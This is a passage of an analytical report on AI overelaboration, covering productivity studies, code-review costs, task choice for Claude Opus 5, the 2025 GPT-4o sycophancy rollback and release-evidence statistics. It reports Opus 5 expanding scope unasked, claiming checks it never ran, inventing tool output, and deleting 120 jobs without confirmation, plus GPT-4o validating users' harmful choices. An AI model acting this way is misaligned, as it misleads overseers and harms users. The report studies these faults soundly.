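The calculation treats all the extra code as useful, so an overelaborate model should do worse than the calculated result. In the illustrative code case, an hour of review covers 400 lines, of which only 100 are useful. Real teams can respond by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, which the calculation leaves out.

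The 30% rise in releases may also overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people need longer to find them. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where the benefits could be different.

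### How one company doubled its output

He et al. followed a single company more closely. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

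Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted the tools, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the usual 5% level. AI probably raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

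The usual signs of poor quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

The review cost in the formula looks small in these results partly because people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

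We can't tell whether the company was right to do this. Automated reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch. Merge and revert rates over a few months wouldn't reveal code that works today but is hard to change next year, which is one of the more likely results of overelaboration. A steady merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality when the people approving changes become more lenient.

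The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. After the target was set, the median was 66 lines for AI-written changes and 41 for the others. Even after allowing for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Some of the additional lines may have been padding, but the developers also shipped proportionally more features and bug fixes, which need more code than routine maintenance.

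A wider study suggests that other companies have the same review problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 718 firms and concluded that code review limits how much firms gain from AI agents. After firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which firms completed planned tasks did not change significantly (UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). The average time to merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48 (TechRadar, *AI agents are great at writing new code*).

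The two studies differ on how much rework the code needed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than others. Across the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Heavier use of automated review might explain the difference, since people at the first company approved many changes without comment.

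### METR's trials

The best-known evidence that AI tools can slow work down is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

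That trial is now out of date because the tools have improved a great deal since. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust these estimates much. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is larger than the measured one. Some developers also wrote different amounts of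 documentation and tests when they used AI, so the work wasn't always the same with and without AI.

Productivity gains also depend on the setting. He et al. found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's early result, which came from mature projects whose developers knew the code well.

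METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) used a different design. Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The note describes a pilot on one task, but its design suits a release decision better than those of the earlier trials because it compares a new model with an older one. Most users now choose between models rather than deciding whether to use one at all. However, the pilot measured how fast the script ran, so a participant who submitted four times as much code as necessary would not have scored worse unless the extra code slowed the script down. A developer that wanted to account for overelaboration would also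 have to time someone reviewing the result.

### Why these studies can't give the cost of overelaboration

None of these studies separates overelaboration from the other effects of using AI. When a developer starts using an agent, the agent may write faster, make different mistakes, attempt larger changes and add things nobody asked for, all at once. Any of these could explain the longer review times in Chen and Stratton's firms or the gap between code written and software released in the data from Demirer and colleagues.

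Many of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues counted were useful tests, so larger changes don't prove padding. Overelaboration can also do harm even when the overall result is good. If a model doubles someone's output and padding cancels a third of the gain, a study will still show a productivity gain.

In the illustrative code case, a field study would find that people saved 66 minutes with the model, which looks like a success, but not that they could have saved 156. To measure the additional 90 minutes, researchers would have to give people the same model with its habit reduced and count the time of everyone who handled the result.

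### When one person generates and another reviews

The formula adds up time as though one person did all the work. In many companies, one programmer submits a change and a colleague reviews it, so the person who saves time isn't the one who loses it.

Suppose this happens in the code case. The programmer saves 240 minutes of writing, spends 30 on instructions and expects to spend 24 redoing the work, for a gain of 186 minutes. That gain is the same whether the patch has 200 lines or 800, but the reviewer spends 30 minutes on the short patch and 120 on the long one. Because the padding takes up only the reviewer's time, the programmer has little reason to ask for a shorter patch.

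The reviewer would also have needed 30 minutes to check 200 handwritten lines, so the company's net gain from using the model is 96 minutes with the padding and 186 minutes without it. A company that counts only merged pull requests, like the company in He and colleagues' study, measures the programmer's gain but not the reviewer's loss.

The same thing happens with prose that has many readers. If someone sends the 1,200-word text to ten colleagues and they all read it in full, the 900 unnecessary words take them 45 minutes in total, while using the model saved the sender only 30. The group would have been better off if the sender had written 300 words by hand.

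Evidence from code review suggests that AI-generated code creates extra work for reviewers, and that some of this work is left undone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

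Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved such contributors' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is surprising because outsiders are less likely to know what a project needs.

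*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. If so, a company might narrow the gap more by limiting how much unreviewed code one person can submit than by changing the rules for everyone.

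A reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves whoever maintains the code later to work out what the extra lines do, possibly after the programmer has left and without knowing that nobody asked for them.

The developer of the model bears hardly any of the burden of reviewing padded output. When customers pay by the token, padding brings in revenue, although under a flat subscription it adds to the developer's computing costs. An adopter can ask its own reviewers how long they spend on AI-generated work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to ask its customers, who employ most of the people who will review the model's output.

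## Which tasks such a model is fit for

An adopter can avoid many of the problems caused by overelaboration by choosing the right tasks. Claude Opus 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has published evidence of where the model works well and where it gets stuck.

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports broad productivity gains in engineering and analysis, particularly on "verifiable, well-scoped tasks", meaning tasks with clear limits and a result that someone can check. On more open-ended work, the company found two weaknesses, over-engineering and self-verification loops. Several times the model wrote checks before it had any results, spent hours debugging those checks, and ran out of time.

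### Long tasks with and without a clear target

The most detailed example is the 24-hour protein-design campaign, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Of the two runs with an early snapshot of Opus 5, one delivered 17 designs and the other delivered none. These runs used the high and max effort settings, but Anthropic doesn't report which setting led to which result, or how well any of the designs worked.

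Opus 5 does well on some long tasks. In ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic gave each model five sessions of up to a million tokens of context each. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth, while Mythos 5 went from 84% to 93%. Opus 5 probably did well because the original program gave it a fixed target.

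The biology tests support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In one, models had two hours to learn from measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences, and Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then gave the models 24 hours and eight attempts, grading each one so they could improve on it, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one. In another 24-hour test, models had one chance to submit predictions of which modified virus shells would assemble correctly, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5.

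These results suggest that Opus 5 struggles most when it has to decide for itself what counts as progress and when to stop. This explanation is tentative because the tests differ in many other ways.

### More effort doesn't always help

Outside pilot users told Anthropic that Opus 5 overthought problems and performed worse at higher effort levels. Opus 5 showed a similar effect on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark of 150 tasks taken from real pull requests. The benchmark's grader checks whether a project could merge the patch without a person editing it first. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 got its best score, 53.4%, at medium effort. Scores fell above high effort because the model made more changes than the task required. The grader penalises changes outside the task even when they are good, so some of them may have been improvements.

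More effort did help on harder problems. FrontierBench has 74 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44% at xhigh (the next level up) and 43% at max. Anthropic treats the last two scores as not really different. An adopter can't choose one effort setting for everything, because a setting that suits a difficult simulation may produce an oversized patch for a simple bug.

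Some outside users had the opposite complaint, that Opus 5 did less than they asked. Anthropic notes that some of the pilot feedback doesn't match what it found when it tried to measure the same problems. For example, in a test of whether models would investigate a failing computing job properly before acting, Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. But the right conclusion was always to leave the system alone, so the test wouldn't detect a model that left a job half done.

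The training records make the complaint more plausible. In one case, Opus 5 wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its reasoning, then submitted the program without running it. A model that often checks its work too much can still skip an important check, so adopters shouldn't treat this habit as a substitute for their own tests.

### Five criteria for choosing tasks

We know of no published criteria for choosing tasks for a model that tends to overelaborate. We inferred the five below from these test results and from Anthropic's advice to users.

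The task should have a result that can be checked without relying on the model's judgement, such as by a test suite, a known answer or a measurement. Anthropic found cases in training, mostly in mathematics, where Opus 5 claimed to have done reasoning or checks that didn't appear in its private reasoning. So the model's statement that it has verified its work is weaker evidence than a test result from another program.

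The task also needs a clear stopping point, such as a page loading in under two seconds. "Make this page faster" doesn't have one, even though speed is measurable. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code describes a script that runs the user's test whenever the model tries to finish, and makes the model continue if the test fails. After eight failures in a row, Claude Code lets the model stop anyway. The script doesn't make the model stop once the test passes, so the instructions still have to make clear that passing is enough.

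A time or token budget limits how much a loop can waste, but it doesn't guarantee a result. The protein-design campaign had a 24-hour limit, and one run still produced nothing. The user can reduce that risk by asking for a usable first version early. Spending and delegation may need limits too, because Opus 5 readily hands parts of its work to subagents, which are other model instances it directs. Anthropic warns that this multiplies cost and time on small tasks. Anthropic's tools let users cap spending and the number of subagents running at once, and these caps work even if the model ignores an instruction.

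The work should take much less time to review than to do. Anthropic advises users to ask for evidence, such as test output or a screenshot, because looking at it is faster than repeating the check. The evidence should come directly from the tool where possible, since Opus 5 sometimes invented output during training.

Any mistake should also be reversible. In one scenario from Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 had a reminder that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic found that Opus 5 used tools less recklessly than earlier models but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Withholding permission to delete things is safer than relying on a written rule.

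The first three criteria mainly limit wasted time, while the last two limit the harm a bad result can do. A task doesn't have to meet all five. For example, nobody can run a test on the first draft of a speech, but the speaker can read it in a few minutes and throw it away if it's bad.

The table applies the criteria to three tasks.

| Criterion | Bug fix with a failing test | Long research project | Reply to a person in distress |
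|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable result | Yes | Only for some parts | No reliable test at the time |
| Clear stopping point | Yes, when the tests pass | Often not | Not for the conversation as a whole |
| Time or token budget | Easy to set | Possible, but may end with no result | A limit on length can help |
| Cheap review | Yes, if the patch is small | No, it may need an expert | Usually nobody reviews it first |
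| Reversible actions | Yes, before release | Analysis yes, spending no | No |

### A bug fix

Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file, and a programmer has a test that reproduces the crash. Fixing the crash is a good task for Opus 5. The main remaining risk is scope expansion, because a patch can pass the test and still contain unwanted changes.

Anthropic often saw this when it reviewed Opus 5's training. The model added fixes, tests, new files and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In one session, the user only asked how a feature worked. While preparing the explanation, the model found a bug in its own earlier code. It considered asking whether to fix the bug, then changed the code, added six tests and edited two pieces of documentation. It told the user what it had done and offered to undo the changes.

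The fix may well have been useful, but a user who asks for an explanation doesn't expect to review a patch. In every training episode that Anthropic's reviewers read in full, the model disclosed its additions, but sometimes only partially, so a programmer should check the list of changed files as well as the model's summary.

When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, Opus 5 recovered its performance on most of the FrontierCode tasks where extra changes had hurt it. For an ordinary bug, medium effort and a one-sentence instruction about scope are a reasonable starting point.

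The task becomes less suitable if nobody can reproduce the bug. If a crash happens once a week on a customer's computer, the model has no test to pass and no obvious place to stop. It might produce a long patch that guards against every possible cause it can identify, and the programmer wouldn't know for weeks whether any of it had worked.

### A long research project

A research project usually contains some tasks that suit Opus 5 and others that don't. Cleaning a dataset or speeding up a simulation can have a clear target, but deciding which hypothesis deserves another month of work doesn't. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its own research, where AI tools bring substantial gains on specific, well-scoped tasks, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. That finding covers AI assistance across the company, not Opus 5 alone.

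An adopter can give the model the well-defined parts of a task and leave the rest to a person. In the protein-design campaign, the user might have asked for 30 provisional, ranked designs within eight hours. The model could have spent the next eight hours improving them and the last eight checking them, with a person looking at the results after each stage. If the model had got stuck at the second stage, the user would still have had 30 designs, though perhaps poor ones.

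We know of no published test of this arrangement. The researcher would also have to spend time dividing the project sensibly and judging the provisional results. A team that chose the model because none of its members was an expert in the subject might not be able to do either.

Coding projects may not need closer supervision. Anthropic says Opus 5 does best on difficult coding tasks when it gets the complete specification at the start and can then run without interruption. This fits the ProgramBench results, because a detailed specification describes what the finished program should do.

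### A reply to a person in distress

Long replies are a more serious problem when the reader is struggling. Anthropic found that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to reduce the danger to someone who may harm themselves. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, its replies tended to be "overly long and circuitous", which could overwhelm the reader.

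The extra content could also do harm directly. The model sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help while trying to persuade them to seek it. In conversations about disordered eating, it more often calculated calorie totals and body mass index to show how serious the problem was, although specialists advise against drawing attention to such numbers. Unlike an unwanted function, which a programmer can delete, a message can't be taken back once someone in crisis has read it.

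Before release, Anthropic changed the system prompt in its Claude chat app to tell the model, among other things, to be concise where appropriate and not to name methods of self-harm. The company reports that the change meaningfully reduced the problem. In the app, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 90% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 69% through the programming interface without a system prompt.

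Shorter replies may not explain all of that difference, because the new prompt changed several things at once and the model always used its thinking mode in the app but only sometimes through the programming interface. Opus 4.8 showed a similar difference between the two settings, scoring 85% and 61%. Each Opus 5 figure has a margin of error of nine percentage points, so Opus 5 may be no better or worse than Opus 4.8 here.

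On these criteria, Opus 5 without safeguards is a poor choice for a service that people may turn to in a crisis. A company that deployed it there would need to write and test its own system prompt and give users a quick route to human help. Companies that build on the model are encouraged by Anthropic to add safeguards similar to the ones it uses itself.

Excess length also affects answers to ordinary medical questions. HealthBench Professional grades models on 525 conversations written by physicians. Opus 5 scored 73.4%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 70.3% and Opus 4.8 at 60.3%. After an adjustment that penalises long answers, Opus 5 fell to 59.8%, behind Mythos 5 at 66.0% and only 2.4 points ahead of Opus 4.8. A large part of Opus 5's lead therefore depended on ignoring length, though the adjustment doesn't measure whether clinicians found the shorter answers more useful.

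Refusals can also be too long. In May 2026, Anthropic noted "a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals" in the system card for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's refusals were often even more substantive. In tests on violent extremism and hateful content, it more often answered false claims with relevant law or research, which might help someone who asked in good faith. But a short refusal would have been safer for requests to help coordinate deceptive social media posts, where Opus 5 sometimes explained its reasons in enough detail to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such posts.

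### A flaw cited as a limit on danger

Anthropic used these weaknesses to argue that Opus 5 was less dangerous than its test scores suggested, not that it was good enough to release.

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better, so those tests couldn't show that Opus 5 was less capable. Anthropic instead pointed to the protein-design runs and the two weaknesses. It concluded that a model that gets stuck checking its work, or spends its time on marginal details, is less able to replace an expert in open-ended research.

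This argument doesn't involve weighing overelaboration against productivity, so it doesn't support the idea that a model's usefulness justifies releasing it with a bad habit.

Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection against biological misuse as Opus 4.8, partly because it judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5. If users can remove that weakness with a better prompt, Opus 5 becomes more useful for legitimate research, but there is also less reason to think that level of protection is enough.

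### Whether better prompting would remove the weakness

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks why Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, needs stricter biology safeguards if Opus 5 doesn't. He rejects Anthropic's explanation, writing "I'm not buying it." He is concerned with what a smart user could get out of the model. He thinks such a user would intervene, change the instructions or try again rather than let it sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 campaign. He also suspects that Anthropic may have set the effort level too high.

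His argument is strongest for scope expansion. The FrontierCode result shows that a brief instruction can remove most of the problem on ordinary coding tasks, although Anthropic doesn't give the improved score. Anthropic's guidance also assumes that users can control scope. It suggests telling Opus 5 to deliver what the user asked for at the intended scope, and to mention any better approach in a sentence before continuing with the original task. The suggested wording also tells the model to finish the whole task, which may help with the complaints that it did too little.

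Instructions to do less can cut out useful work. When a code-review prompt asks only for serious problems, Opus 5 may follow the instruction literally and report fewer bugs. Anthropic recommends asking for every problem and filtering the list afterwards.

The evidence on self-verification loops is weaker. Anthropic advises removing verification instructions, including any that tell the model to check its work with a subagent. This conflicts with the company's general guide to Claude Code, which lists a verification subagent as one way to get a second opinion. An adopter who follows that guide could make Opus 5's tendency worse. Removing such instructions only helps if the prompt contains them, and Anthropic doesn't report that the protein-design prompts did. We also know of no test showing that a prompt prevents loops on long research projects.

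The effort setting can't easily explain both failures either. One run used max effort, but the other used high, the default for the released model. A lower setting might still have worked better. Anthropic says that low and medium effort give strong quality for far fewer tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions several suggestions from early users that less effort than expected can even improve results. These accounts agree with the pilot reports and FrontierCode, but they aren't controlled comparisons on research tasks.

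Trying again is more promising, since Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5. If, for illustration, one run in four succeeded, four independent attempts would produce at least one success about 68% of the time. The user would also have to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for a program with a test suite, but may take an expert or a laboratory for a set of proteins.

Supervision has a similar limit. Anyone can notice that a model has delivered nothing for eight hours, and can set deadlines without knowing any biology. Telling a useful check from a pointless one takes more knowledge, which a team without an expert may not have. Mowshowitz is probably right that a competent user could have avoided the worse of the two failures, the run that ended in silence, but it is much less certain that the same user could have obtained 30 good designs.

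Anthropic could test whether better prompting overcomes the flaw by repeating the campaign with the released model at medium effort, with staged deadlines and an instruction to deliver before checking. Until someone does, the possibility that such prompting works is a reason not to rely on the flaw as a safety margin, because a determined user can try many prompts.

The same uncertainty is a reason for an adopter to experiment on tasks where failure does little harm. A software team could take 20 bugs it has already fixed, run Opus 5 on them with and without the scope instruction, and compare the size of the patches and the time needed to review them. It would have to repeat part of the experiment after moving to Opus 5.5, since Anthropic lists effort calibration among the differences between the two models.

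## What evidence is enough to justify release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model to the public before it can see most of the consequences, whereas a software team that tries Opus 5 on 20 old bugs can drop the model the same afternoon if the patches are too long. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the evidence had been favourable, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

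### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update was sycophancy rather than overelaboration, but the company's account of its decision to release it is unusually detailed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to ChatGPT's memory and to the freshness of its data.

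During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on a weighted mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. One change in the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to this mix. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each of the changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

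The combined model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, adds that engineers had made many versions and narrowed them to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In the A/B test, users preferred a version that staff called HH, and they were more likely to come back to it daily.

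OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend time talking to each candidate, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to the company, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times report, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. That would have been a clearer warning, and the difference matters because a company can overrule a vague concern more easily than a specific one.

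No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against the doubts of a few experts. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

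### Why user approval couldn't settle the question

Users may well have liked the new version, as the A/B test indicated, but people can prefer an assistant that makes their judgement worse.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common this kind of validation is. They gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

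The researchers then ran the three experiments that Wu and colleagues summarise. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 800 participants a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model, and each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with it over eight turns.

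Participants who received the sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

A developer that compared these two assistants on ratings and return visits would have chosen the one with the worse effect on its users. A larger A/B test would only have made the developer more confident in that choice. The test would also have missed the harm to the other person in the conflict, who wasn't using the assistant and so couldn't rate it.

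Another weakness of OpenAI's A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. The test therefore partly measured whether training had increased what it rewarded, so it wasn't independent evidence that the model was better.

Cheng and colleagues did not test the April update. Their participants were English speakers in the United States. The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones, without a neutral version, and measured what people intended to do, usually after a single reply or conversation. But the main finding held in all three experiments, including the one about real conflicts.

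User approval is better evidence about faults users can see. Someone who has to scroll past 900 unnecessary words notices and may give a lower rating. But users don't notice every problem with long answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
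|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | How often a known habit appears on fixed prompts | Habits that nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert testing | That something is wrong, even if no metric covers it | How often it happens |
| Automated audits | How the model acts in thousands of simulated situations | How common those situations are in real use |
| Pilot use | Costs that build up over real work | Problems that affect people unlike the pilot group |
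| A/B tests | Whether the new version changes users' ratings or habits | Harm that users don't notice or that affects others |
| Outside testing | Whether results hold up when someone else chooses the tests | Anything the testers lack the time or access to examine |
| Field trials | Whether people work or decide better with the model | Rare failures and slow effects |

Offline tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are good for tracking a tendency from one version to the next, but they can make a model look safer than it is. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall.

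Even a test of the right tendency may not be enough. SycEval, a general test of how models respond when users push back, ranked models in a different order from a test of pushback in medical conversations. A developer that had run only one test could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other setting.

Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, don't represent real use and are recognisable as tests.

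Williams and colleagues instead replay conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, keep the opening turns and have the candidate model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, they compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. That figure excludes smaller changes, and a replay can't show where a conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start.

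Expert testing and pilot use are the best ways to find unanticipated faults. Testers can explain why an answer felt wrong, which a thumbs-down rating doesn't capture. Pilot use also lasts long enough to reveal faults that a single reply wouldn't show, such as Opus 5's repeated checking. But testers' reports rarely show how often a fault occurs, and testers know more about AI models than most users do. A sensible next step would be to turn each complaint into a test. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples of what felt off and then compared the old and new models on similar prompts.

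Field trials come closest to measuring what matters. They randomly assign people to one model or another, then measure the results of their work or decisions instead of their opinion of the model. The third experiment by Cheng and colleagues is similar to a field trial, as is METR's pilot in which people used two different Claude models on the same research task. Such trials are expensive, and their results can come too late. Cheng and colleagues published theirs 11 months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. But an eight-turn conversation takes much less time than publication, so a developer could probably run a similar comparison before a major release.

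### What small samples support

Two failures in two attempts and no failures in 300 attempts both leave more doubt about how often a model fails than they seem to.

An early snapshot of Opus 5 failed to deliver the full set of protein designs in both of its 24-hour runs. Suppose that each run has the same chance p of failing, and that one run doesn't affect the other. The chance that both fail is p × p. To find the lowest failure rate compatible with this result at one-sided 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

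p² = 0.05

p = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

Two failures in two runs make a very low failure rate unlikely, but an adopter can't tell from them whether the model usually fails at such projects or usually succeeds. A model that failed 5% of the time would fail both runs only once in 400 such tests, while a model that failed 22% of the time would do so about once in 20.

The same method gives an upper limit when nothing goes wrong. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a single success is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result:

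(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model has no failures in n trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a model that passes all of 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time. If three of the 300 trials had failed, the upper limit would have been about 2.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the failure and on how many people use the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week in which the failure could occur, a 1% rate would mean 5 million failures a week.

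Small tests usually miss very rare behaviour. If a model tried to get round a security restriction once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 300 tasks would miss it 97% of the time.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Wu and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty by conversation or by task, instead of treating every sentence as separate evidence. A similar problem may affect the roughly 4,000 investigations in Anthropic's audit of Opus 5.5. If they were 4,000 independent trials, the upper limit on the rate of a fault that never appeared would be 0.075%. If they were 2,000 scenarios run twice each, and the model did the same thing both times, the limit would be 0.15%.

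### Testing the model that users will get

Good evidence about one version of a model can be irrelevant to another. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted the ranking of one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena). Users of the site enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers.

Maverick ranked second on LMArena, but Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" rather than the version it released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. It fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd. The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

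LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta had some defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that the model's name on the site included "Experimental". Meta also denied having trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, later said the published results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. However, The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama.

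Whatever Meta intended, the votes were evidence about a model that the public couldn't download. The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that a developer that wants an unreleased model on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

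A developer can make the same mistake in good faith by relying on tests of an early snapshot. Later training may have fixed the fault or made it worse. The safest course is to repeat the important tests on the release candidate, including those that earlier snapshots passed.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates creates a different problem, because the winning score is likely to be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, purely by chance. Meta's variants presumably did differ in quality, so this example illustrates the bias but doesn't estimate its size in Meta's case.

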